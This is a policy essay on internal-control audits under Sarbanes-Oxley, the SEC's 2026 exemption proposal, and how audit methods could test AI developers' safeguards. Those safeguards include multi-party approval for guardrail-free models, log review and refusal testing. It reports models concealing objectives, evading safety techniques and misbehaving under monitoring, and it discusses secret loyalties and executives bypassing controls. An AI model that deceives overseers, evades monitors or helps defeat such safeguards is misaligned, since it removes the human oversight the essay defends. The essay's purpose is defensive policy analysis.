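Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies* recounts testimony from the 2025 hearing about a drug developer that became subject to Section 404(b) in 2021, before it had any revenue, and had since spent roughly $11 million on it. That is well over $2 million a year, more than Cunningham's average for the largest companies, though the figure is probably not typical.

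### Why small companies pay proportionally more

Much of the compliance work is the same whatever the size of the company. Someone has to write down who may approve a payment, restrict access to the accounting software, test that the restrictions work and keep the evidence for the auditor. On Cunningham's figures, compliance costs about 0.1 percent of float each year for a company with a $1 billion float, and about 0.02 percent for one with a $10 billion float.

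Small companies may also need more testing relative to their size. GAO cites research finding that large companies can afford better control systems, which reduce their auditors' work. A company with three accountants may have to hire a fourth just so that nobody approves their own entries.

Some of the mandate's costs do not appear in company budgets. Allen (2025), a researcher at Brigham Young University, told the same House subcommittee that Section 404(b) may reduce innovation at young companies. According to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*, these companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less often. Allen argued that such costs need not depend on a company's size, so exemptions based on size could miss them. Cunningham added that, to stay below the threshold, some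 companies buy back shares or borrow instead of issuing stock. The hearing leaned toward critics of the Act, and John Coates, a Harvard law professor whom the Democrats had invited, was the only witness to praise its benefits.

A law that covered only the largest AI developers would avoid most of the problem of fixed costs. If safeguards cost a few million dollars a year to document and test, a company that spends billions on computing would hardly notice, but the same duties could seriously burden a start-up with 20 employees.

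### Did the Act shrink the stock market?

Critics also blame the Act for driving companies off the stock market. Cunningham testified that the number of public companies had fallen from about 6,500 to about 4,000 since the Act, while the number of large private companies had grown from about 2,000 to about 12,000. He named private credit and mergers as other causes, but argued that regulation was the cause Congress could most easily change.

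The number of listed companies began to fall too early for the Act to be the only cause. It peaked at more than 8,000 in 1996, six years before Congress passed the Act.

There is better evidence that the Act drove some very small companies out of the public markets. A RAND Corporation study, reported by Insurance Journal (2006), found that small public companies became 53 percent more likely to sell themselves to private buyers in the first year after the Act, compared with similar foreign companies. The effect appeared only among companies worth less than about $20 million and was gone after five quarters. Cunningham said that more than 200 companies left the public markets voluntarily between 2003 and 2008, citing the cost of Section 404(b). Any with a float below $75 million were avoiding an audit that the SEC kept postponing and Congress eventually canceled.

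Cunningham's examples of large companies that went private, such as Twitter and Walgreens, are less convincing. Twitter sold for $44 billion, so an annual compliance bill of around $2 million can hardly have influenced the decision to go private. Its buyer, Elon Musk, may have disliked disclosure rules for other reasons, but an exemption from the control audit would not have removed those rules.

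The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 offers a partial test because it relaxed several rules for newly listed companies, including the attestation requirement. One study that GAO reviewed found that eligible companies that had publicly filed for an initial public offering were about 33 percent more likely to complete it. But new listings rose in 2013, fell in the following years and had not returned to their 2013 level even in the busy market of 2021. GAO concluded that the law's effect on listings was unclear. The JOBS Act also changed too many rules at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the attestation exemption.

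Sarbanes-Oxley probably pushed some very small companies off the public markets in its first years and may have discouraged others from listing. The evidence that it caused most of the long decline in the number of listed companies is weak. Companies can now raise far more money privately than they could in 2002, and selling to a larger company has become a more attractive alternative to listing.

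### How the exemptions grew

The size threshold for Section 404(b) began as a rule about filing deadlines. In 2002 the SEC created a category called "accelerated filers", meaning companies with a public float of at least $75 million, and required them to file their annual and quarterly reports sooner. When it applied Section 404, the SEC used the same category to decide which companies had to comply first, and gave smaller companies more time.

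Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that small companies needed no further delay because new guidance and a new auditing standard would reduce their costs (Accounting Today, *SEC's Cox*). The SEC nevertheless kept postponing the audit for them, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis.

The new Section 404(c) exempts any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer". The $75 million threshold comes from the SEC's definitions of those terms, not from the text of the exemption. Congress also asked for a study of companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the scope of the audit unchanged.

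The JOBS Act added a temporary exemption for "emerging growth companies", now defined as newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. The exemption lasts up to five years, but a company loses it early if its revenue or borrowing exceeds a set limit, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer, which currently requires a public float of at least $700 million.

In 2020 the SEC used its power over the definitions to exempt companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float under $700 million, mainly to help businesses such as drug developers that spend years on research before selling anything. It declined to extend the exemption to all companies it classed as small because it worried that their accounts would become less reliable. In 2026 it proposed an exemption for companies many times larger.

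### The proposal of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed replacing its overlapping filer categories with two. Large accelerated filers would still need an attestation, and everyone else would be exempt. The figures below come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) and use 2024 data.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
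|---|---|---|
| Public float that triggers an attestation | $75 million, or $700 million if revenue is below $100 million | $2 billion |
| Minimum time as a reporting company | 12 months, or up to 5 years for emerging growth companies | 60 months for every company |
| How the company measures its float | Share price on one day | Average price over 10 trading days, in two consecutive years |
| Companies that need an attestation | About 2,740 (46%) | 1,146 (19%) |

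Under the proposal, a company would need an attestation only if it met both the size test and the time test, so even the largest new company would be exempt for at least five years. About 81 percent of companies would be exempt, including 1,596 that now need an attestation, or nearly 60 percent of those now subject to the requirement.

The SEC justifies the $2 billion threshold by arguing that the $700 million line it set for large accelerated filers in 2005 now captures a larger share of companies than it did originally. In 2005, about 18 percent of companies were above that line, and they accounted for nearly 95 percent of the market's total float. Rising share prices have since put 35 percent of companies above it. A $2 billion threshold would roughly restore the original proportions, since companies above it hold 93.5 percent of the total float. But the $700 million line determined how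 quickly companies had to publish their reports. Companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million also needed an attestation in 2005, so the proposal would make the audit requirement much narrower than it was then.

The SEC also argues that lower costs would persuade more companies to go public and stay public, giving investors more choice and more information than they get from private companies. It estimates that the proposal would save companies about $1.9 billion a year, but that includes savings from shorter disclosures, so the savings on the audit alone would be smaller. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. That is about $250,000 for each company the proposal would exempt, close to GAO's median.

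The SEC acknowledges that investors would probably lose some assurance about the accounts. It notes that managers would still have to assess their controls, and auditors would still have to report any material weakness they found to the audit committee. Companies could also buy an attestation voluntarily, though fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies did so in 2024. The SEC suggests the loss could be limited because the newly exempt companies would generally be larger and more established than those already exempt, and analysts are likely to follow many of them more closely. In recent years, about 5 percent of large accelerated filers reported a material weakness, compared with 16 percent of other accelerated filers and 42 percent of the rest.

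These figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Audited companies may report fewer weaknesses partly because they expect an auditor to find them, and so fix them before year-end. Weaknesses last longer at companies outside the accelerated categories, where about a quarter had reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 0.4 percent of large accelerated filers. Small companies have less money for repairs, so the audit can't explain the whole difference. Research on earlier exemptions has produced conflicting results, and nearly all of it concerns much smaller companies than those the SEC now wants to exempt.

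### Georgiev's objections

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simplifying the categories but urges the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He argues that many of the newly exempt companies are neither small nor new to public reporting. His main example is GE Vernova, an energy-equipment company that General Electric split off. It has a float of $144 billion, about 75,000 employees and about $38 billion in annual revenue. It already pays for an attestation, but the proposal would exempt it because it has reported under its own name for less than 60 months. GE HealthCare, another part of the old General Electric, and the social media company Reddit would also be exempt.

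The example seriously weakens the case for the 60-month rule. GE Vernova can easily afford the audit, and it has already built the systems that a new company supposedly needs time to build. Allen's findings don't support the rule in this case either, because they concern businesses at an early stage of development, and a newly listed company isn't necessarily a young business. Georgiev suggests letting existing large filers keep their status and setting a much shorter waiting period for big companies that split off from public ones. The SEC had itself asked whether the very largest new companies should have to provide an attestation sooner, and its answer will matter a good deal for newly listed AI developers.

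Georgiev also rejects the SEC's reassurance that the companies still covered account for 93.5 percent of the market's float. That might satisfy someone who owns a small part of every company, but securities law requires each company to inform its own investors, and a person whose savings are in one exempt company gains nothing from the audits of the others.

He objects on legal grounds that Congress made the JOBS Act's exemption temporary, with clear conditions for ending it, while the SEC would make exemption the permanent default for any company that stays below $2 billion. He questions whether the SEC's power to define a filing category extends that far. He also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political significance. If the SEC adopts the proposal and someone sues, a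 court may have to decide how much of Section 404(b) an agency can remove by changing a definition.

The proposal was still pending in November 2026. The formal comment period ended on July 20, but the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) lists letters and meetings well after that, including a November 9 meeting between SEC staff and a group representing foreign companies. The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq, the Council of Institutional Investors and two US senators have submitted comments.

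### Pressure on the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the audit regulator (the PCAOB) and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, largely because its parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, and so it would have needed 60 votes.

The SEC can weaken the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board without a vote in Congress, because it controls the board's membership, budget and standards. The board voted in September 2026 to ease its quality-control standard, so audit firms may face looser supervision even when they audit companies that still need an attestation.

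### What lasted and what an agency could change

Congress has left most of the Act's duties on executives and directors in place. Chief executives and finance chiefs still sign certifications, managers still assess internal controls, and audit committees still choose the auditor. The 2026 proposal would not change these duties. They cost relatively little, and Congress wrote most of them directly into the statute for nearly every public company.

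The outside audit of controls was more vulnerable. It cost more, it gave thousands of companies a reason to lobby against it, and after 2010 its scope depended on definitions that the SEC could rewrite. The SEC's proposal would leave Congress's limits on the JOBS Act exemption in the statute but make them almost irrelevant, because a company that outgrows that exemption would usually qualify for the one based on the SEC's definitions.

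An AI law would have the same weakness if it required outside testing of safeguards but let a regulator decide which developers counted as large. The developers with the most to gain from an exemption would also have the most money to spend on lobbying for one. A number fixed in the statute can become outdated, as the drift of the $700 million threshold shows, and a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model could become outdated much faster than one based on market value. A legislature could let the regulator adjust the threshold but bar it from exempting any developer whose models have specified dangerous capabilities. The regulator could then exempt small companies, but not the developers the law was mainly written for.

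## What would a control mandate for AI safeguards require?

Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor COSO's framework specifies which controls a company must have. A legislature that wanted AI developers to keep particular safeguards would have to decide the details itself, such as how many people should approve copying a dangerous model and who they should be.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) provides a list of safeguards to start from. It examines how one person or a small group could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country, and concludes that leaders of AI developers, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so.

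### What Davidson and colleagues propose

Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most serious security threat, since executives may have, or may demand, permission to use a guardrail-free model, so they want security that holds against even the most senior staff. A developer could allow access to guardrail-free models only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or require several people to approve access. It could also stop keeping such models, removing guardrails only when a particular safety test requires it and perhaps deleting the resulting model afterwards.

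They also recommend separation of duties, which means dividing a job among teams so that nobody controls all of it. One team might write the rules for a model's behavior, another turn them into training data, and a third train the model. The main aim is to stop anyone from giving a model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. Several people would review all the code for developing a model. Staff would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store the fingerprint in several places, so that later checks could reveal tampering.

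The models should refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around the developer's security or insert secret loyalties into a model, and several independent groups should test these refusals. Some misuse looks like ordinary work unless many sessions are examined together, so the developer should log how people use its models and have reviewers compare the activity with each user's role. Finally, a designated team should try to defeat all the safeguards together under realistic conditions.

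The list rests on argument and existing security practice, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. One of the hardest to close is fine-tuning, in which staff adjust a model by training it further. Researchers do this often, and any fine-tuning run might produce a model that ignores its rules. A law would therefore have to cover creating models without guardrails as well as access to existing ones. The safeguards could also slow research, and a court could order a developer to hand over its logs.

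Some developers report similar practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), five developers describe their own practices in response to a survey by the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Two said that they give staff access to guardrail-free models only temporarily and only for a legitimate research need. One said that it logs all staff inputs to its models and all the models' outputs, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.

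### Turning the list into controls

Davidson and colleagues want governments to require these safeguards, but they don't say what an auditor should test or which failures a developer should have to report. The table below fills in those details. The basic safeguards come from their list, but the objectives, audit tests and thresholds for a material weakness are extrapolations from the PCAOB's auditing standard, which defines a control objective as a specific target for judging whether a control works.

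| | Multi-party authorization | Logging with review | Refusal safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control objective | Nobody can create, copy or use a guardrail-free model alone, or with the help only of subordinates | Someone independent learns promptly of every sensitive action | Models decline the requests that the law specifies, whoever makes them |
| Control | Software withholds access until at least two people approve, one of them outside the requester's chain of command | The system records sensitive actions automatically, where the people involved cannot alter the record, and reviewers check them against users' duties | The developer trains models to refuse, adds filters, and tests each version before staff use it |
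| Evidence it leaves | The request, its purpose, each decision and the date access expires | The log, the alerts and the reviewers' notes | Test requests and results, linked to the fingerprint of the tested model |
| Auditor's test | Submit a request with one approval and see whether the system blocks it; read every approved request | Perform known actions and see whether they appear; compare the log with separate records | Have independent testers try new requests on the version in use |
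| Material weakness | One person could obtain access alone or replace the approvers | An executive or administrator could act without leaving a record, or nobody independent reads the alerts | The model complies too often with forbidden requests, or staff are using an untested version |

The auditor's tests in the table are demanding because the PCAOB ranks kinds of evidence by strength. Asking staff whether a control works is the weakest and, under its standard, never enough alone. Observing the control and inspecting documents are better, and repeating the control independently is best. The standard also bars auditors from inferring that a control works from the absence of errors, so a developer could not pass by pointing out that nobody had ever misused its models.

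Two parts of the financial standard would need to change. Under that standard, a company's controls can be effective even if staff occasionally fail to follow them, because one missed approval among thousands of payments seldom matters. But a single unauthorized copy of a model without guardrails could do all the harm the law is meant to prevent, so for a short list of actions, the law should probably treat any unapproved case as a material weakness.

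The financial definition also depends on whether controls would catch a misstatement in time. For annual accounts, a correction before publication is usually soon enough. A copied AI model may be impossible to recover, so the most dangerous actions need preventive controls, and the law should set a deadline in hours or days for detecting the rest.

The law would also have to define which models it covers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering any system that poses a higher risk than everything the developer has released to the public. A model could qualify by being more capable or by having fewer safeguards, so the law would cover guardrail-free models as well as new models that staff use before release. Maheshwari and colleagues note that this period often lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic's staff had its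 Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it. However, a developer could narrow its own duties by releasing a dangerous model, since its other models would then no longer be riskier than its public ones. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would avoid this.

### Choosing the approvers

Two approvals protect a model only if the same person cannot win over both approvers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approver has a 5 percent chance of being complicit, meaning willing to approve a request that he or she knows is improper. If the two are independent of each other, the chance that both are complicit is:

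0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

Now suppose that both report to the executive who wants the model. If one is complicit, there is a 50 percent chance that the other is too:

0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent

The control still requires two approvals, but it is now ten times as likely to fail. Adding a third approver from the same department, with a 50 percent chance of going along if the first two do, lowers the risk only to 1.25 percent, while adding an independent one, with the original 5 percent chance, lowers it to 0.125 percent.

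A law should therefore specify what positions the approvers hold in the organization as well as how many there are. At least one could report to a board committee that also controls that person's pay and dismissal. Even then, the approvers are unlikely to be fully independent, because colleagues may trust the same leader and believe the same false explanation, as some of WorldCom's staff did.

The approval software also needs protection. The PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on the data it uses, as a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates. Approval software depends on its list of approvers. Changing that list, or switching off the software or the log, should be at least as difficult as obtaining a model. Under separation of duties, nobody who requests access would also manage permissions, and no administrator could change permissions alone.

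Requiring two approvals for every experiment would make research very slow. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could allow work with both good and bad uses by default, then review the logs carefully. Alternatively, models could decline such work until several people had approved it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals, because they could produce more powerful models without guardrails. A mandate could likewise require advance approval only for the most capable models and rely on logs for small experiments.

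### Searching the log

A large developer's log will contain far more actions than anyone can read. Financial auditors often deal with large numbers of records by checking a sample. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large audit firms and calculated that their usual settings imply samples of 22 to 59 items for testing a control. An auditor who checks 59 items and finds no failures can be 95 percent confident that the control fails less than 5 percent of the time. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests that a limit on the failure rate of about 5 percent or possibly less is reasonable when the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample.

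But 5 percent of 100,000 logged actions is 5,000. Suppose that a log of that size contains just five overrides, and an assessor checks 60 actions at random. The chance of finding at least one override is:

1 − (1 − 60/100,000)⁵ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the assessor would have to check a share of the log, *f*, that satisfies:

1 − (1 − *f*)⁵ = 0.95, so *f* ≈ 0.45

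That is about 45,000 actions. Random samples can show whether staff generally follow a procedure, but they are almost useless for finding a few deliberate violations.

Auditors looking for override instead pick out suspicious journal entries. The PCAOB staff guide *Audit Focus* (2025) tells them to consider entries in seldom-used accounts and entries made by people who do not usually make them. An assessor could similarly pick out every action that involved a guardrail-free model or a change in permissions. If there were 400 such actions, the assessor could read them all and find the five overrides, provided that the log was complete and the overrides were recognizable. A random sample of 60 of the 400 would have only about a 56 percent chance of including at least one override.

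Completeness is harder to check. As the PCAOB explains, auditors cannot find missing items by sampling the recorded ones, so they must start from a source that would include them. Its staff say a common deficiency in audits of smaller companies is failing to test whether the set of journal entries is complete. At an AI developer, the assessor could compare the log with computing and storage records kept by a different team or an outside supplier. If a cluster of chips ran for three weeks and the log contains no matching job, the developer should have to explain what the chips were doing.

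The assessor would also need logs for the whole year, because an attestation of AI safeguards should cover that full period, unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, which judges controls only as they stand at year-end. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an assessor who arrives at the end of the year cannot examine the first 11 months. Developers should therefore keep records of sensitive actions until at least the end of the next audit.

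An annual audit would still come too late to stop most misuse, so someone has to review the log continuously. The research organization Forethought points out that AI systems should be easier to audit than people because they create records as they work. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that governments log their use of AI comprehensively and that software automatically flag suspicious behavior by AI systems to an oversight body. A developer could send similar alerts to a committee of its board.

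*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, because monitoring had revealed behavior that tests before deployment missed. The problem was the model's own conduct, though, and monitors may find it harder to report their chief executive than to report a model. Davidson and colleagues add that later review helps mainly when a wrongdoer needs many harmful responses from a model, since the reviewer will be too late if one response is enough.

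### Why refusals need different tests

Approval software that blocks a request today should block the same request tomorrow, unless someone changes the program or its data. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors use benchmarking. Auditors test an automated control once, and in later years they may only have to confirm that nobody has changed it, as long as the company's controls over software changes are still effective. They repeat the full test from time to time.

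Benchmarking would not work for refusals. A model may refuse a request in one form and comply with it in another, so testers can only estimate how often it complies. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help an authoritarian state influence public opinion in another country. It presented the requests in four ways, and most of the models helped at least some of the time. Rates of fact-checking ranged from 3.2 to 80.8 percent across the models.

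If an assessor sends a model 300 forbidden requests and it refuses them all, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1 percent of similar requests. That could still be as many as 1,000 out of 100,000. The result also provides little evidence about requests unlike those in the test, which is why Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to do the testing.

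The tests should also vary who is asking. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality or language, or on whether the user is a person or an AI agent. For a mandate aimed at a developer's leaders, the assessor should also compare how the model responds to an ordinary employee and to the chief executive. A model fails the control objective if it defers to the chief executive, even if it reliably refuses everyone else.

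A new version of a model needs new tests because further training may change what it refuses. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators a safety case for their riskiest internal systems, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. Developers should update the argument within 14 days if a change invalidates it, and report every three months because many small changes can together make a system much riskier. Tests of refusals could follow the same schedule, with an extra round before staff start using a major new version. The fingerprint would let the assessor confirm that staff are using the version the testers examined, though any separate filters would need their own check.

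A mandate that simply rewarded refusals could do harm. Quelle and colleagues found that compliance by all but one of the Chinese-developed models was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for factually grounded claims critical of China than for comparable harmless claims. A developer's leaders could similarly train a model to refuse to help employees document misconduct. The assessor should therefore include legitimate requests in the test and count wrongful refusals as failures too.

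Refusals also cannot make up for weak approvals. Under PCAOB standards, a control can compensate for a defect in another only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Refusals sometimes fail for unpredictable reasons, so they would not meet that standard. A guardrail-free model has no refusals, so its developer has to rely on approvals and logs to control it.

### Controls that keep the others in place

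All three safeguards fail if executives can change the rules that govern them. Accounting research also gives some reason to care about company-wide arrangements, since Donelson and colleagues linked fraud specifically to entity-level weaknesses. A mandate would therefore have to specify who may suspend a safeguard, who employs the people who operate it, and who is told when something goes wrong.

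A committee of independent directors should have to approve any change that weakens a safeguard, and the developer should have to report the change to the regulator. The committee should also hire and dismiss the head of safeguard testing. Executives should not hold administrator rights or approve their own requests. Staff and contractors should be able to contact the committee confidentially, as employees can contact an audit committee under Section 301.

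Some leading developers currently seem to fall short of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. If these companies handled requests for models without guardrails the same way, their executives could have the final say on their own requests.

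The PCAOB lists ineffective oversight by the audit committee and any fraud by senior management, even if the amount is too small to matter to the accounts, as indicators of a material weakness. An AI standard could copy both. If a chief executive knowingly bypassed an approval to save a few hours, the assessor should treat it as evidence of a serious defect, even if the model never left the company.

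Entity-level controls also need enough people who could notice a problem and object. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of a developer's own research, which would leave fewer such people. They recommend that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. They also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. A law could require a person to make each approval, so that a developer could not replace both approvers with software the chief executive controls. A determined leader might still dismantle these arrangements, but would first have to overcome the directors and the regulator.

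### One request, from approval to audit

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer asks for a copy of the company's best model without guardrails. The stated purpose is to prepare a takeover bid, and the copy would go on a server that only the chief executive can use. The request goes into the access system with its purpose, the server's name and the length of time requested.

The software forwards the request to two approvers. The head of model testing, who reports to the chief executive, approves it. A safeguards officer, who reports to a committee of the board, asks why the ordinary model would not be enough, gets no convincing answer and refuses. The software withholds the copy, and the log records the request, both decisions and her reasons.

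She might have approved a better request. If the testing team had wanted to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, both approvers could have given the team a week's access through a monitored interface. The team could have done its work without anyone receiving a copy of the model.

The chief executive then tells an administrator to make his chief of staff an approver. The administrator cannot do this without a second administrator and the committee's consent. The system notifies the committee of the refused request and the attempted change the same day. The committee's chair asks the chief executive for an explanation, and the directors decide whether he should keep his access to the company's models. In a genuine emergency, the directors can grant an exception, record their reasons and tell the regulator.

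At the end of the quarter, the chief executive and the head of security sign a certification modeled on Section 302. They list every guardrail-free model the company created or used, every exception and every attempt to change the approval rules, and state that they know of no others. Leaving out the attempt to add the chief of staff would make the certification false. The details go to the regulator in confidence, as Maheshwari and colleagues recommend for reports on insider threats, because a description of the controls could help someone defeat them. The public learns only whether the signers consider the safeguards effective.

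An outside assessor later follows the request through the entire system. Using a test account, the assessor submits another request with only one approval and tries to change the list of approvers without the committee's consent. The assessor reads every entry about guardrail-free models, compares the log with the storage records and interviews the administrator without managers present. If the company restricts this work, the assessor should have to decline to give an opinion or withdraw, as a financial auditor must, and should also tell the regulator.

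If the test shows that a single administrator could have changed the list, the company has a material weakness, even though the administrator never did so and the chief executive never received the model. The officers' statement that the safeguards were effective was wrong, and the regulator would want to know whether they knew that when they signed it.

If the safeguards officer had been complicit, the software would have recorded two valid approvals and released the copy. The committee would have heard about it the same day, months before the audit, but it could not have recalled a model from a server that only the chief executive controlled. If the company had allowed access only through a monitored interface run by another team, the committee could have ordered that team to cut off access. A mandate should therefore require monitored access even for approved requests, and allow separate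 copies only when a test cannot be done any other way.

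## How much of this does the law already require of AI developers?

Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to AI developers whose shares trade on an American stock exchange, and several newer laws address AI directly. Together they require developers to report a good deal about their safeguards. None of the main laws requires two people to approve the copying of a model without guardrails, and their drafters were mostly concerned with threats from outsiders, careless staff and the models themselves.

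### When Anthropic must certify its controls

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have complied with Sarbanes-Oxley for years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined them in November 2026. It announced on November 20 that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's first certifications will probably come with its annual report for 2026. A newly listed company normally files its first quarterly report for the quarter after the last one covered in its prospectus. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had added its third-quarter accounts to the prospectus before listing. Companies don't file a separate report for the fourth quarter, so the next report would be the annual one, due by the end of March 2027. Chief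 executive Dario Amodei and the chief financial officer will have to certify it under both Section 302 and Section 906.

The SEC lets a newly public company leave management's assessment of its financial controls out of its first annual report. The signers may also omit the parts of the Section 302 certification about those controls, but they must still say whether the company's disclosure controls are effective. Anthropic's first assessment under Section 404(a) should therefore appear in its report for 2027, which it will file in early 2028.

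The auditor's first attestation should fall due in the same report. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a non-accelerated filer, so it is exempt for now. But according to the law firm MoFo's briefing *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*, a company with a public float of at least $700 million becomes a large accelerated filer after 12 months of reporting. Anthropic will pass the 12-month mark before the end of 2027, and the shares in its offering were worth more than 130 times the required float. It can't use the exemption for emerging growth companies either, because by Rijo's figures its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was $1.38 billion, above the limit for a whole year.

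If the SEC adopts its proposed 60-month waiting period, the first attestation would probably be delayed four years, to the report for 2031, which Anthropic would file in early 2032. That date is an inference from the proposed rule, but Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements* confirms that new companies could put off the attestation for five years regardless of their public float. Management's own assessment would still be due in early 2028. Until the first attestation, no outsider would have to give an opinion on the financial controls of a company that, according to Rijo, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

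Even if the attestation came promptly, readers would learn little from it about AI safeguards. The auditor would test whether Anthropic records its revenue and computing contracts correctly, and who can change the billing and accounting software. At a company where AI writes much of the code, that could include checking that a person approves the AI's changes. The auditor could report a material weakness if one engineer can alter the billing system alone. But copying a model doesn't change the accounts, so the auditor could have no reason to ask whether one executive, acting alone, can copy Claude.

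### What Anthropic tells its investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic is unusually frank about the limits of its control over its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including its safety research. If Claude behaved in unintended ways, it could undermine that work, introduce vulnerabilities into later models, or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how safe they are.

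Anthropic also warns in the amended filing of November 2, as quoted by Rijo, that it expects it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is AI dramatically accelerating progress.

If a company warned investors that it might lose track of who was posting entries in its ledger, it would have to consider whether it had a material weakness in its financial controls. The SEC has no equivalent test for a company that might lose track of what its AI is doing. Anthropic has to describe that risk to investors, who can then decide whether to buy its shares.

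The warnings Nolan quotes are about models and outsiders who misuse them. Investors worried about the company's leaders have to look at who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A company whose initial members are the seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds that share, so the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. But they cannot choose most of the board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

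The trust probably matters more than the founders' votes for restraining a chief executive. If Amodei wanted to remove a safeguard and most of the directors objected, the founders could not simply vote them out. This is an entity-level control, and WorldCom had nothing like it. But it only works if the directors hear about the problem and have the final say.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that the chief executive has a large say in routine decisions. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the company's risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve an assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. In other cases, the chief executive is one of the two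 people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough, even though he is the person a law against misuse by leaders would most need to restrain.

Outside shareholders can do little about this. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust's terms, they must hold at least 10 percent of a defined class of voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, 10 percent of the shares in the public offering alone would cost more than $9 billion. Sharma advises boards to require a record of who overrode a safety decision, and why, before the release goes ahead. COSO's distinction between intervention and override supports this advice, but no securities rule requires developers to follow it.

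### Where the duty to report stops

A listed developer's disclosure controls must bring its signing officers any information that the company has to report. If the chief executive has secretly taken a copy of a guardrail-free model, the controls would give him no new information. The chief financial officer may not know, though, and good controls might alert her. She would then have to decide whether the company must report what he did.

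Often the company would not have to tell investors about its safeguards, since no SEC form requires it to say whether two people must approve access to its models. If it had told investors that nobody could obtain a model alone, and the chief executive had copied one alone, that statement would be false. The two officers who certify the company's reports would risk liability if they knowingly repeated it. A warning can also mislead investors. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for warning that security failures might happen when, they alleged, managers knew that one already had. A developer might face the same claim if it warned that models "could" escape its controls after one had done so. Shareholders would have much less to sue over if the company had never described its safeguards.

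This gives developers a reason to say little. Anthropic takes on more legal risk by describing its release process in a prospectus than a rival does by publishing nothing. Similarly, Rice and Weber found that companies that reported their weaknesses were penalized more often than those that did not.

Since 2023 the SEC has also required companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks. These rules come closer to protecting AI models, since a company would probably have to report a foreign government's theft of one. But the SEC defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence on the company's systems, so a chief executive who approved his own request could argue that nothing unauthorized had happened. The official definition of financial controls has the same gap.

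### SolarWinds

For a few years, the SEC tried to use the old accounting-controls law against companies with poor computer security. If it had succeeded, it might have been able to regulate access to AI models too.

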